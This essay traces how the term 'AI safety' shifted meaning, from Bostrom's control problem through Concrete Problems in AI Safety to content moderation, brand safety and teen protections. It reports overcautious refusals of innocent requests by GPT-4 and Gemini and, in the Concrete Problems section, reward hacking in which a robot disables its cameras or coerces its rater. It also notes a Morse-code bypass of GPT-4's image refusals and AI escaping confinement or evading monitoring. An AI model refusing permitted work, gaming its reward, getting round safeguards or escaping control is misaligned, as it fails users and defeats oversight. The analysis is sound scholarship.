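In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book of the period, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred the term "control problem" to "AI safety". He meant the question of how people could stop a superintelligence from acting against their interests. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retell one of his examples, in which someone orders a machine to make a million paperclips and then shut down safely. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting, and it has a reason to turn the whole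 planet into counting equipment.

"Control" is more specific than "safety" because it refers to what people would lose. But it also suggests a hostile machine trying to break free, while the paperclip machine is not hostile to anyone.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The accompanying list of priorities ranged from unemployment, privacy and legal liability for self-driving cars to the control of superintelligent machines, so even researchers who thought extinction far-fetched could comfortably sign the letter. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for its first research grants, a gift it announced as money to keep AI "beneficial".

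The letter, the most public document of these years, had "beneficial" in its title, a word Muehlhauser had found unserious. Timelines Wiki lists the letter and the conference as signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream. But its timeline applies "AI safety" retrospectively to anything that now seems relevant, starting with the seventeenth-century story of the Golem of Chełm, a clay servant that crushed its maker. It is therefore poor evidence of what people called their work at the time.

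### The catastrophic meaning and the six cases

In its catastrophic sense, "AI safety" means preventing human extinction or other very large disasters that advanced AI causes or helps someone cause. Burden and colleagues use the narrower term "AI existential safety" for preventing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance.

A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is outside the catastrophic meaning of "AI safety", because it injures one person and its software does only one kind of task. A faulty update that made every self-driving car in a country accelerate at once would be harder to classify. It might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but the software would be no more advanced than before.

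The bank's unfair loans and the embarrassing pictures also fall outside this meaning of "AI safety". Researchers who studied unfair decisions had their own field, fair machine learning, with workshops and later a conference. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) say in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that this field and AI safety had no common origin.

The depressed teenager doesn't count either, however badly the chatbot behaves. This is probably the hardest exclusion to defend to an outsider, since most people would call the case a safety problem. The definition also doesn't specify whether small harms count when added together. A chatbot that made 100 million people slightly more depressed would do enormous damage in total, but few people would call it the kind of catastrophe Yampolskiy and Fox feared.

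Helping a novice make a pathogen counts as a catastrophic risk if the pathogen could start a devastating pandemic, but not if it could only poison a few people. A narrow program for designing viruses could help cause such a pandemic without having any goals. Yampolskiy and Fox's account of catastrophic risk leaves out this case, because they feared a machine pursuing its own goals and thought narrow AI could not do harm on this scale.

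The central case of AI safety in the catastrophic sense is a system that escapes human control. Yampolskiy and Fox say a machine has escaped if it breaks a confinement protocol, which forbids it to exchange unauthorised information with the outside world. A weak program could do that without harming anyone, so an escape belongs to AI safety in this sense only if the system is capable enough for the loss of control to end in disaster.

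The term "AI safety" does not include any of these conditions. "AI" can refer to a spellchecker, and "safety" to preventing falls on a wet floor. Writers who wanted the catastrophic meaning had to add "AGI" or "long-term", or rely on readers who already knew what they worried about. Even the word "catastrophe" does not indicate how large the harm is. Fox and Das's book on medical AI was announced with a warning that small errors in hazardous settings "can spell human catastrophe", and they had hospital patients in mind.

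### What the word offered and what it cost

People who worried about superintelligence had a reputation as eccentrics. Burden and colleagues recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed two leading figures who predicted the singularity, a point at which technology advances incomprehensibly fast, on or beyond "the visionary fringe". "Safety" was a word that engineers used every day. It implied a technical problem that sensible people could work on, and they could use the word without accepting any predicted date for superintelligence.

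*Branding*, a later post, argues for "AGI safety" over "alignment" partly because engineers, politicians and military leaders "start nodding and smiling" when they hear "safety". It also argues that the word is usefully broad, covering forecasting as well as methods such as confining a machine or limiting it to one task. The post explains the word's appeal well, but a later argument for using the word can't show why anyone adopted it before 2016.

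Muehlhauser's post is better evidence, but it suggests only that some people at MIRI wanted a name that sounded technical and would not repel researchers. He doesn't mention a plan to make the name cover car crashes too, so the later claim that the field broadened the term on purpose needs other support, such as the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Because "safety" was an ordinary word, nobody could keep others from using it. A researcher in medical software had at least as good a claim to it as someone studying AIXI, and a longer record of working on safety. Once funders began to support "AI safety", computer science departments would also have a reason to relabel their existing work, as chemists did when "nanotechnology" was fashionable. A narrower term such as "superintelligence control" would have been harder to apply to other work, but it would also have kept the science-fiction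 associations that MIRI was trying to lose.

Dean and colleagues think the names of such fields "ought not be taken too seriously", because researchers in all of them agree that AI should be both safe and fair. That is reasonable advice for a reader comparing research methods, but it is less useful to someone who wants to fund only work on extinction risk and receives an application headed "AI safety".

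By 2016 Yampolskiy himself was using "AI safety" more broadly. He and Fox had exempted narrow AI from their concern, but *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) counted narrow AI's failures as safety failures. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) The paper used reported failures of existing AI systems to predict those of future ones. It rated safety failures in narrow AI as moderately serious, on a level with failures in cybersecurity, and treated failures of general AI as fundamentally different.

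## Accident research as a shared meaning

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave AI safety a subject that people could work on whether or not they feared superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), they wrote about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from the poor design of a real AI system. They mentioned in passing that people often called the prevention of such accidents "AI safety" in public discussions.

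An accident in this sense happens when a designer has an aim in mind, even a vague one, and the system used to pursue that aim causes unexpected harm. The harm can be of any size, but harm the designer wanted does not count.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Most machine learning systems learn by adjusting themselves to score well on an objective function, a formula that measures their performance. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

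| Problem | What is wrong with the design | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The formula scores the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The formula has a loophole | Switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The real goal needs human judgement, which is too expensive to use often | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
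| Safe exploration | The robot has to try unfamiliar actions in order to learn | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the one where the robot trained | Wash the office pets with soap |

Researchers had already written extensively about safe exploration and seen reward hacking in experiments. In one, a program meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute that the existing work was scattered across largely unrelated papers (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He wanted to bring it together and update it for modern neural networks.

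### From a vase to a catastrophe

Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room. It earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one point for every second it takes. The direct route takes 10 seconds but knocks over a vase, and the route around the vase takes 12. The robot would score 90 for breaking the vase and 88 for sparing it, so it breaks the vase. (The vase comes from the paper, but the numbers are invented.)

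The designer wanted the robot to maximise 100 − *t* − *D*, where *t* is the time in seconds and *D* is the damage to everything else, but told it to maximise 100 − *t*. Leaving out *D* has the same effect as setting the penalty for damage to zero. If the designer deducted 50 points for breaking the vase, the robot would go around it. But it might still short out a socket or scrape the walls, and nobody can list every object in the building.

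The same problem arises if the robot is replaced by a far more capable machine that can save the same two seconds by cutting off a city's electricity. It also scores 90 for cutting the power and 88 for leaving it on. *D* may now include thousands of deaths, but the formula still omits it. Amodei and colleagues wrote more generally that an agent scored on one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage". The objective of Bostrom's paperclip machine also omits the damage it causes.

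Reward hacking can likewise grow from a nuisance into a danger. An office robot that earns points for seeing no mess can shut off its cameras. If a person awards the points, a capable agent has a reason to coerce or hurt that person to get more points.

The vase and the blackout may still need different solutions. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for having too much influence, measured by how precisely its actions control its surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence on this measure, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent with access to the button could therefore score as nearly powerless. They gave this as one reason the idea would not work as it stood.

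A more basic difference is that engineers can learn from small accidents, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. If an advertising system goes wrong, the company can replace it and lose only some revenue. An engineer can likewise break a dozen vases while improving the formula.

### Was the broadening deliberate?

David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up research at the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *Alignment and Safety, Part One* that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to legitimise concern about extinction, by broadening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. The paper's acknowledgements thank him for detailed feedback, so he knew the project at first hand, though he presents the motive as his own view.

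Krueger's date can't be right for the term itself, which Hibbard had used in 2003. But Krueger could be right that the people worried about extinction began to use it more broadly around then, and for that reason.

Several of the paper's authors had been in contact with them. Open Philanthropy, a funder with an interest in risks from advanced AI, records that Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a blog post named after the paper, Karnofsky (2016) called four of the six authors friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, and recommended the paper to anyone wondering whether work on the risks from advanced AI was feasible.

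The best evidence for Krueger's account comes from a conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Chris Olah later helped to start. One speaker, evidently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". He says many people did not take safety seriously at the time, so the plan was to collect problems that researchers already considered reasonable and find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. Looking back, he thinks the ones chosen were "not really the right problems", but he values the paper as a "consensus-building exercise".

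Amodei gave a more technical account in 2016. He told his interviewer, Seth Baum, that he became interested in safety after seeing speech recognisers work well for unaccented Americans and terribly for other people. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but preferred problems he could test on existing systems, a difference he called "tactical". He added that Bostrom's scenarios would probably come about through the same problems in a machine more powerful than humans.

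These accounts are compatible. Amodei could sincerely believe that small and large accidents had the same causes while Olah used that belief to win over sceptics. It worked on at least one sceptic, Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 paper on robots and Asimov's first law and was by then a prominent critic of fears about superintelligence. In Conn's transcript, Amodei quotes Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

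The connection with advanced AI was public, and a sceptic who joined the work because of problems like those of cleaning robots could easily have found it. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) described its problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper cites Bostrom's book, sets superintelligence aside because discussing it can become too speculative, and predicts that the problems will matter more as AI improves.

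The broadening seems to have been deliberate but not deceptive. It did dilute the term for people who wanted it to mean preventing extinction. Krueger mentions Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK institute, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. But "AI safety" had never worked well in that narrower sense without an added "AGI" or "long-term".

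In 2016, the claim that small and large accidents are continuous was a good argument about formulas, backed by examples from video games, advertising and simple circuits. Calling it a discovery would be too generous, because there was no superintelligence to test it on.

### "Short-term" and "long-term" safety

Once "AI safety" covered everything from broken vases to human extinction, people needed a way to say which part they meant. They often called the everyday problems "short-term" and the dangers of very advanced AI "long-term".

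Ariel Conn, who introduced Amodei's interview, watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and did not want to think about superintelligence. But the research they described often concerned control, transparency and bias, and Conn suspected that advanced systems would raise the same issues. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied that if people could solve overpopulation now, they would not have to worry about it later.

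Krueger objects to the terms "short-term safety" and "long-term safety." He says the first lumped the ethics of AI, including fairness and accountability, with keeping cars from crashing, although the people working on them were in almost entirely separate fields. The second implied that extinction was far off, which he says never seemed right to him. He now thinks AI capable of ending humanity may arrive within a few years.

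The second complaint is more serious, because labels such as "long-term" confuse how soon a harm might come with how bad it would be. A narrow program that helped someone design a pandemic virus could kill millions next year, while minor harms, such as office robots breaking vases, might still be happening in 2060. Calling extinction "long-term" also gave busy researchers an excuse to put it off.

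In 2016, though, most people who used the distinction probably thought superintelligence was far away. Amodei told Baum that researchers were "nowhere near" systems with the full range of human behaviour. The vocabulary suited that belief but made anyone who disagreed harder to understand.

### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people worried about superintelligence should talk about "AI accidents", as defined in *Concrete Problems*, instead of "AI risk". He thought this would bring the two sides together. His examples included a self-driving car that crashes, a racist algorithm in the courts, a household robot that cooks the cat when someone orders dinner, and a paperclip machine. Accidents can be any size, so a sceptic could agree to prevent the small ones and argue only about how large they might get.

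The new name would also make clear that nobody expected the machines to be malicious. Listeners who heard "AI risk" tended to imagine killer robots and dismiss the subject. He pointed out that engineers talk about preventing car accidents, not about "car risk". An official who was too embarrassed to raise extinction at a meeting could raise accidents, and the largest accidents would be on the agenda unless somebody objected.

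Readers found several faults with the idea. One said "AI accidents" made him think of robots bumping into things, which would describe most work in robotics, and he wondered what a student signing up for an AI safety course should expect to learn. Another warned of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a speaker defends an easy claim and then behaves as if he had established a harder one. Everyone wants to prevent accidents, but that doesn't commit anyone to Bostrom's view of superintelligence. A third objected that an accident is a departure from a machine's normal behaviour, whereas the fear about superintelligence is that its normal behaviour, following its instructions thoroughly, would be the disaster.

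In the discussion, one defender of the proposal also made a franker case for breadth than any in *Concrete Problems*. He or she argued that if narrow AI safety and AGI safety became separate fields, AGI safety would probably get too little money because fewer people wanted to work on it. If the two shared a name, money for everyday problems was more likely to spill over to AGI safety. This is close to the strategy Krueger describes, but it is one person's comment and doesn't show what *Concrete Problems* was intended to do.

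Others were already talking this way. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* refers to "accident risks". When another post, *Proposal*, suggested describing unaligned AI as an accident risk, one reader replied, "Are we not already doing this?"

### Who is to blame for an accident

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the word "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses the developers. If a company knows that its system might kill everyone and builds it anyway because its rivals are doing the same, he would not call the resulting disaster an accident. He preferred the term "structural risk" for risk that comes from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology. He allowed that the simplification in *Concrete Problems* was probably helpful for its purpose.

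Several people replied that engineers can call something an accident and still blame someone for it. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX were accidents, and people blamed Boeing for them. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still found plenty of fault. Rob Bensinger thought the real problem was that the word sounds too minor for the destruction of a universe, since people also use it for breaking a plate. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for a disaster that the people who switched on the AI did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that extinction scenarios must involve a villain.

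Accident investigations support both sides of this argument. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with actual failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to step in, had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

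A Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Florida in May 2016 because it could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a safeguard AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did nothing. The NTSB listed overreliance on automation among the main causes, and Tesla had no effective way to make sure the driver was paying attention.

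Raji and Dobbe conclude that better objective functions would not be enough. The companies expected their cars to fail at times, so the safety of other people on the road depended on staff, drivers and managers. A safety case for a taxi has to cover the people who run it as well as the software, so this conclusion would hardly surprise an engineer. It might surprise someone who had read only about the cleaning robot, because the designer's only role in that example is to write the formula.

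Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix once released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and called off a later contest after a lawsuit over privacy. They doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise if the law had not protected those records. A company may get what it wanted from a system that harms other people, and a definition of accidents based on the designer's intentions excludes that harm. Krueger reached a similar conclusion starting from a different concern, the risk of extinction.

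Some of Raji and Dobbe's cases are weaker than others. A cancer hospital in Houston spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, which learned from guidelines and journals because privacy law barred it from patients' records. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment on the evidence of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson did not change its advice. But doctors never trusted Watson enough to use it on real patients, so this was an expensive failure more than an accident. Raji and Dobbe also chose cases to match the problems, so they can't show how often organisations are at fault and how often algorithms are.

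*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a later survey of the evidence. Technical researchers had already widened their own list. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, added monitoring and the hazards of deployment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this as a wider notion of safety because it includes effects on whole systems.

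### The six cases and deliberate misuse

A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a standard accident in the 2016 sense. So is a system escaping control, unless its operators released it on purpose.

The bank's unfair loan decisions count as accidents if nobody intended them. The model might have learned from too few applicants of one kind, much as Google's photo software had learned from too few faces. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a separate topic, along with privacy and security, but said that many such topics overlap with accidents. If the bank discovers the problem and keeps the model because it is profitable, later unfair refusals are no longer accidents, even though they harm applicants just as much.

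The depressed teenager's case could be reward hacking. If a company trains its chatbot to earn good ratings from users, the chatbot may learn to agree with whatever they say, including a teenager's bleakest thoughts. The company wanted satisfied users and used ratings to measure their satisfaction. The case would be harder to call an accident if the company already knew about this effect.

Google's embarrassing pictures also count as accidents if offence is a harm, because Google did not intend them. Amodei and colleagues did treat offence as a harm, since one of their examples of distributional shift is a language model that produces offensive text without detecting a problem.

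Accident research omits the case in which a novice wants to make a pathogen and the model gives the help requested. Amodei and colleagues put this under "Abuse", another of their separate topics. They distinguished abuse, such as training a hacking program to attack someone, from security, which concerns attacks on someone else's AI, such as fooling a face recognition system. A developer who had trained the model to refuse the novice's request might call its failure to refuse an accident. But if the developer never tried to prevent misuse, the model has worked as designed.

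Accident research therefore added everyday cases to the catastrophic meaning but also excluded a catastrophic one, a person who deliberately uses AI to kill millions. The everyday cases included the car and, in some circumstances, the bank, the teenager and the pictures.

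## Product harms, content moderation and brand safety

Researchers who studied accidents could leave deliberate misuse to another field, but companies that sold chatbots had to deal with it because customers can type anything. Some will ask for pornography, bomb recipes or help with starving themselves. Internet companies already employed trust and safety teams to handle this kind of material.

Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on years of such work, including time at TikTok. Over about two decades, platforms learned to handle grooming, harassment, fraud and terrorist videos by writing rules about what people could post and removing posts that broke them. Early teams often misread other cultures, so they took down harmless posts and left harmful ones up.

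In content moderation and brand safety, "safety" had its own meaning long before ChatGPT. One LessWrong contributor was surprised to learn that companies like YouTube use the word for concerns closer to pornography and racism than to technical AI research, and thought the two meanings had become mixed partly by accident.

Social networks moderate what their users write, usually after they post it, whereas a chatbot company has to moderate what its own product writes and can try to train the product not to produce harmful text at all.

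### From a content policy to a safety score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 report on the model's risks, describes this process in detail. It starts with a content policy, which forbids content such as hate speech and advice on self-harm. OpenAI defined harmful content as content that breaks its policies or may harm individuals, groups or society. Under this definition, anything OpenAI forbids counts as harmful, whatever its reason for forbidding it.

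Before training GPT-4, OpenAI removed documents that its software had flagged as probably containing inappropriate erotic text. After the main training, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers from best to worst. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answer the average rater would prefer, and then adjusted GPT-4 to score well on it.

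RLHF left GPT-4 so cautious that it sometimes refused innocent requests. OpenAI then had another copy of GPT-4 grade its answers against a written rubric. A simple rubric might have four categories: a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, an answer with forbidden content and a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. To teach it the difference, OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible.

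Companies add filters around the trained model. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can check a request before the model answers it and the answer before the user sees it. In 2026, OpenAI still described its approach for GPT-6 Astra as layers of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse.

The last step is to measure how often the model refuses. OpenAI wrote on its product page, *GPT-4* (2023), that it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned". It then immediately reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. A customer reading the page could not tell whether the forbidden requests GPT-4 still answered were for dirty jokes or for instructions on making a bomb.

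### One method for the pathogen and the picture

Refusal training works the same way whatever the subject. Suppose a model gains one point for each correct refusal and loses one for each forbidden answer. One user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, and another asks for a demeaning picture of the company's chief executive. If the policy forbids both, the grader puts both refusals in the same category and the model gains a point for each. The company can forbid a third subject by adding a line to the rubric. It could award more points for refusing the virus request, but the training would still include no explanation of why either request was forbidden.

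The same language model may also control which images a user can generate, because many chatbots pass requests to an image generator. OpenAI thanked an engineer, Shane Jones, for discovering that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused when they were written in plain English.

One of OpenAI's rubrics has a category for refusals that apologise without giving a reason or mentioning safety, the law or company policy. A user who received that reply could not tell whether the company was worried about a catastrophe such as a pandemic or about bad publicity.

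Testing can also combine the two cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of the requests on its own and 99.53% on Anthropic's website, where it also receives standing safety instructions.

A single rate like this can't show which requests got through. Suppose a test has 100 requests in each of 16 areas, including illegal drugs and biological weapons. A model that helped with 85 of the drug requests and no others would score 1,515 out of 1,600, or 94.7%, and so would a model that helped only with 85 of the weapons requests. Anthropic does say that most of its model's shortfall against the previous one came from illegal drugs.

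Occasional failures to refuse are more tolerable for rude pictures than for instructions on making a pathogen. If a million people make a forbidden request and the refusal fails once in 200 times, 5,000 of them get what they wanted. That many rude pictures would briefly embarrass the company, while that many sets of working instructions for a pathogen could lead to a pandemic.

Companies therefore don't rely on refusals alone for requests involving pathogens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so Anthropic adds real-time classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker can try repeatedly and change tactics, and the model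 passes only if it withstands every attempt. This standard is sensible for pathogens but stricter than necessary for rude pictures.

There is still an argument for using the same method to block both erotica and help with causing a plague. Far more people want the erotica, and they put a lot of effort into getting it. A participant in a LessWrong discussion pointed out that when they succeed, it is an early warning that the guardrails don't work. The warning applies mainly to trained refusals, since a separate classifier for biology might still work when the refusals fail.

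### What companies list under "safety"

OpenAI listed twelve "safety challenges" for GPT-4, including false statements, hateful content, bias, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and economic effects. As an example of an economic effect, a chatbot that always names the same bagel shop as the best in New York may entrench businesses that are already successful. OpenAI also listed "acceleration", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would lead rival companies to rush and lower their safety standards. An outside group tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

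By 2025, the word was appearing in the names of metrics. In a table of refusals for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI scored threats, sexual content, advice in regulated fields and instructions for self-harm on a single metric called "not_unsafe".

The 2026 system cards cover a similar range, though the catastrophic parts are much longer than they were in 2023.

| System card | Everyday harms it covers | Catastrophic harms it covers |
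|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | False statements, hate, bias, privacy, lost jobs | Weapons, self-copying, races between developers |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Drugs, eating disorders, child abuse, political bias, elections | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, models acting against their developers' wishes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Self-harm, violence, hate, sexual content, teenagers' emotional reliance | Attacks on well-protected computer systems, evasion of monitoring |

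Anthropic reports everyday harms separately from the most serious risks. Tests for everyday harms appear under "Safeguards and harmlessness" and are called its "standard set of safety evaluations", while the most serious risks have their own chapter, named after the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Astra card opens with seven points about "the safety of this launch" that include both kinds. The first is that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The last includes more consistent limits for users under 18.

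A specialist can easily separate the kinds of safety covered in these documents. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier cards in parts, first covering "mundane alignment" and then sabotage, deception and catastrophic risk, which he called the kinds of safety that matter most. It is harder for someone who sees only an advertisement calling a new model "safer" to tell which kind is meant.

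Trust and safety in its usual sense covers the test cases of the depressed teenager, the embarrassing pictures and the novice's request for a pathogen, because a policy can forbid the content involved. The companies use "safety" more broadly, to also include a system that escapes control, and OpenAI's list for GPT-4 includes unfair allocation, which could cover the bank's loans. The self-driving car is the only one of the six cases missing, because these companies were describing language models.

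### Whom a refusal protects

Brand safety began in advertising. An airline doesn't want its ad beside a report of a plane crash, although the ad would injure nobody. In 2017 AT&T, Verizon and other large companies stopped advertising on YouTube to protect their reputations after learning that ads were running alongside extremist videos. A chatbot company has more reason to worry, because it can't blame a user for writing the offensive text that appears under its logo.

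OpenAI acknowledged the difference in a footnote to the GPT-4 card. Content may be "unwanted" because the user didn't ask for it, in which case a filter serves the user, or because the company would rather not supply it. OpenAI said that filtering the second kind could still be justified by harm to other people or less obvious harm to the user, but that the justification was "less straightforward". It added that labels can themselves cause harm, as when a filter marks a harmless love story as unsafe because the characters are queer.

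A simple test for brand safety is whether a refusal would still serve a purpose if nobody could find out which company made the model.

If a 14-year-old asks for a diet of 500 calories a day and tips for hiding it from her parents, a refusal protects her. A refusal to help a novice make a pathogen protects the public. Both refusals would protect people just as well if the company were anonymous. But if an adult asks for a filthy limerick about the company's founder to read to a friend, a refusal is a matter of brand safety, because there would be hardly any reason to refuse if nobody could trace the limerick to the company.

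A request for a racist cartoon is a mixed case, because the cartoon can hurt the people it mocks as well as embarrass the company that supplied it. Whether an output is acceptable also depends on the audience. OpenAI gives the example of "I will kill you", which may be acceptable in a story but not from a children's chatbot.

A refusal can also protect the company at the user's expense. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked what dose of a drug to inject. The model declined to name a dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flags replies like this for their practical detail, even though many of them discourage drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might give the same advice to prevent infections. A flat refusal would improve the model's safety score, but it might leave a user who injects anyway in more danger.

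Brand safety is a legitimate aim. A newspaper doesn't have to print every letter it receives, and an AI company doesn't have to provide every limerick users request. Office firewalls block games and pornography in the name of security, and few people mind. But protecting a company's image is a different aim from protecting people, and calling both "safety" makes it harder to notice when they conflict.

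### Gemini, and whether anyone confused the terms on purpose

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black American founding fathers because Google had tuned it to avoid image generators' tendency to draw nearly everyone in certain jobs as a white man. Google said that the tuning was faulty and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some ordinary requests.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had announced a similar change to DALL·E 2 in a post about "improving safety". If such a change counts as safety, Gemini's images of the founding fathers were a side effect of a safety measure, so critics could easily cite the episode as an example of "safety" coming to mean politics.

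Mike Solana, the Founders Fund vice president who called the confusion of terms "purposeful", compared the survival of civilisation, in remarks to Albergotti, with whether enough Muslim women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. He thought the confusion helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), whom he considered very good at navigating bureaucracies.

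Albergotti reports that Google had recently moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its Trust and Safety team, so some people who worked on ethics did end up in a department with "safety" in its name. But the move doesn't show that they had asked for it, or that anybody wanted to confuse the public. Trust and safety teams had handled racism and harassment for years, which would make them an obvious place for an ethics group.

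The worry about politics was more widely shared. In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House held a panel on the scope of AI safety. One attendee told Albergotti they feared that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would lead conservatives to dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

A participant in a LessWrong discussion made nearly the opposite accusation, that the people worried about extinction had blurred the meaning of "safety". The participant alleged that safety staff at OpenAI had equivocated between brand safety and existential safety because it gave them more influence within the company. This was one of several examples, and the participant said that finding links for all of them was too much work but offered to look if anyone was interested. Nobody in the discussion supported the claim about OpenAI with a memo or a named witness.

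Others disagreed about whether the two kinds of work were separate. One pointed out that Claude would refuse both a sexy story and instructions for a plague, and would justify both refusals in the same way. This participant suspected that similar teams and techniques were responsible for both. Another replied that safety teams concerned about extinction had developed RLHF, but that different people at the companies did the detailed work on forbidden content. The first participant accepted much of this but maintained that the practical results of alignment research mostly went into what they called corporate censorship.

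Another, more innocent explanation is that researchers can't test extinction directly, so they run an experiment on a small model and explain its importance by referring to the larger danger. Similarly, a psychologist who wants to understand the mind may end up testing 20 students. Researchers have unusual power over what AI companies do, so this habit may have spread into the business.

The public documents confirm that companies used shared methods and a shared vocabulary, but not why they did. A safety team that wanted influence would have had good reason to point out that its techniques also prevented bad headlines. This would have been true, so saying it need not have deceived anyone. Solana and the LessWrong participant also disagree about who gained from the confusion. If both groups benefited from a broad term, it could have spread without either of them planning it.

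### Children and teenagers

In 2025 and 2026, the everyday harm most often called a safety issue was harm to young people who talk to chatbots. Vykhrest wrote after congressional hearings about a leaked Meta policy that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Parents had also sued over the suicides of teenagers who had used AI companions. Vykhrest, who has a background in trust and safety and a fellowship at the French Center for AI Safety, treats these cases as part of AI safety, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control.

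Companies responded with a method they already used, scoring a model's replies against their own rules. In October 2025 OpenAI published scores for an updated GPT-5, in a table that also covered hate and extremism. The score for difficult conversations about mental health rose from 0.273 for the August version to 0.926, and the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI described the tests as new and said the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The scores measure how well the replies followed OpenAI's rules, so they don't show whether users felt better afterwards.

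OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to follow special rules for teenagers. If the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model should not take part in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The surrounding system encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions and gives parents some control. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of OpenAI's tests for under-18s, which cover topics including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Whether the product is safe enough is still open to argument, because the tests are OpenAI's own and the Youth AI Safety Institute had recently rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for this age group.

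Responding safely to a single message is easier than doing so throughout a long conversation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without standing instructions, it gave a harmless reply to more than 99% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 69% (plus or minus nine points). With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, the figure was 90%. The website is for adults only, but the weaker results in longer conversations matter for a case like the depressed teenager's, where the harm builds up over months and no single message need look alarming.

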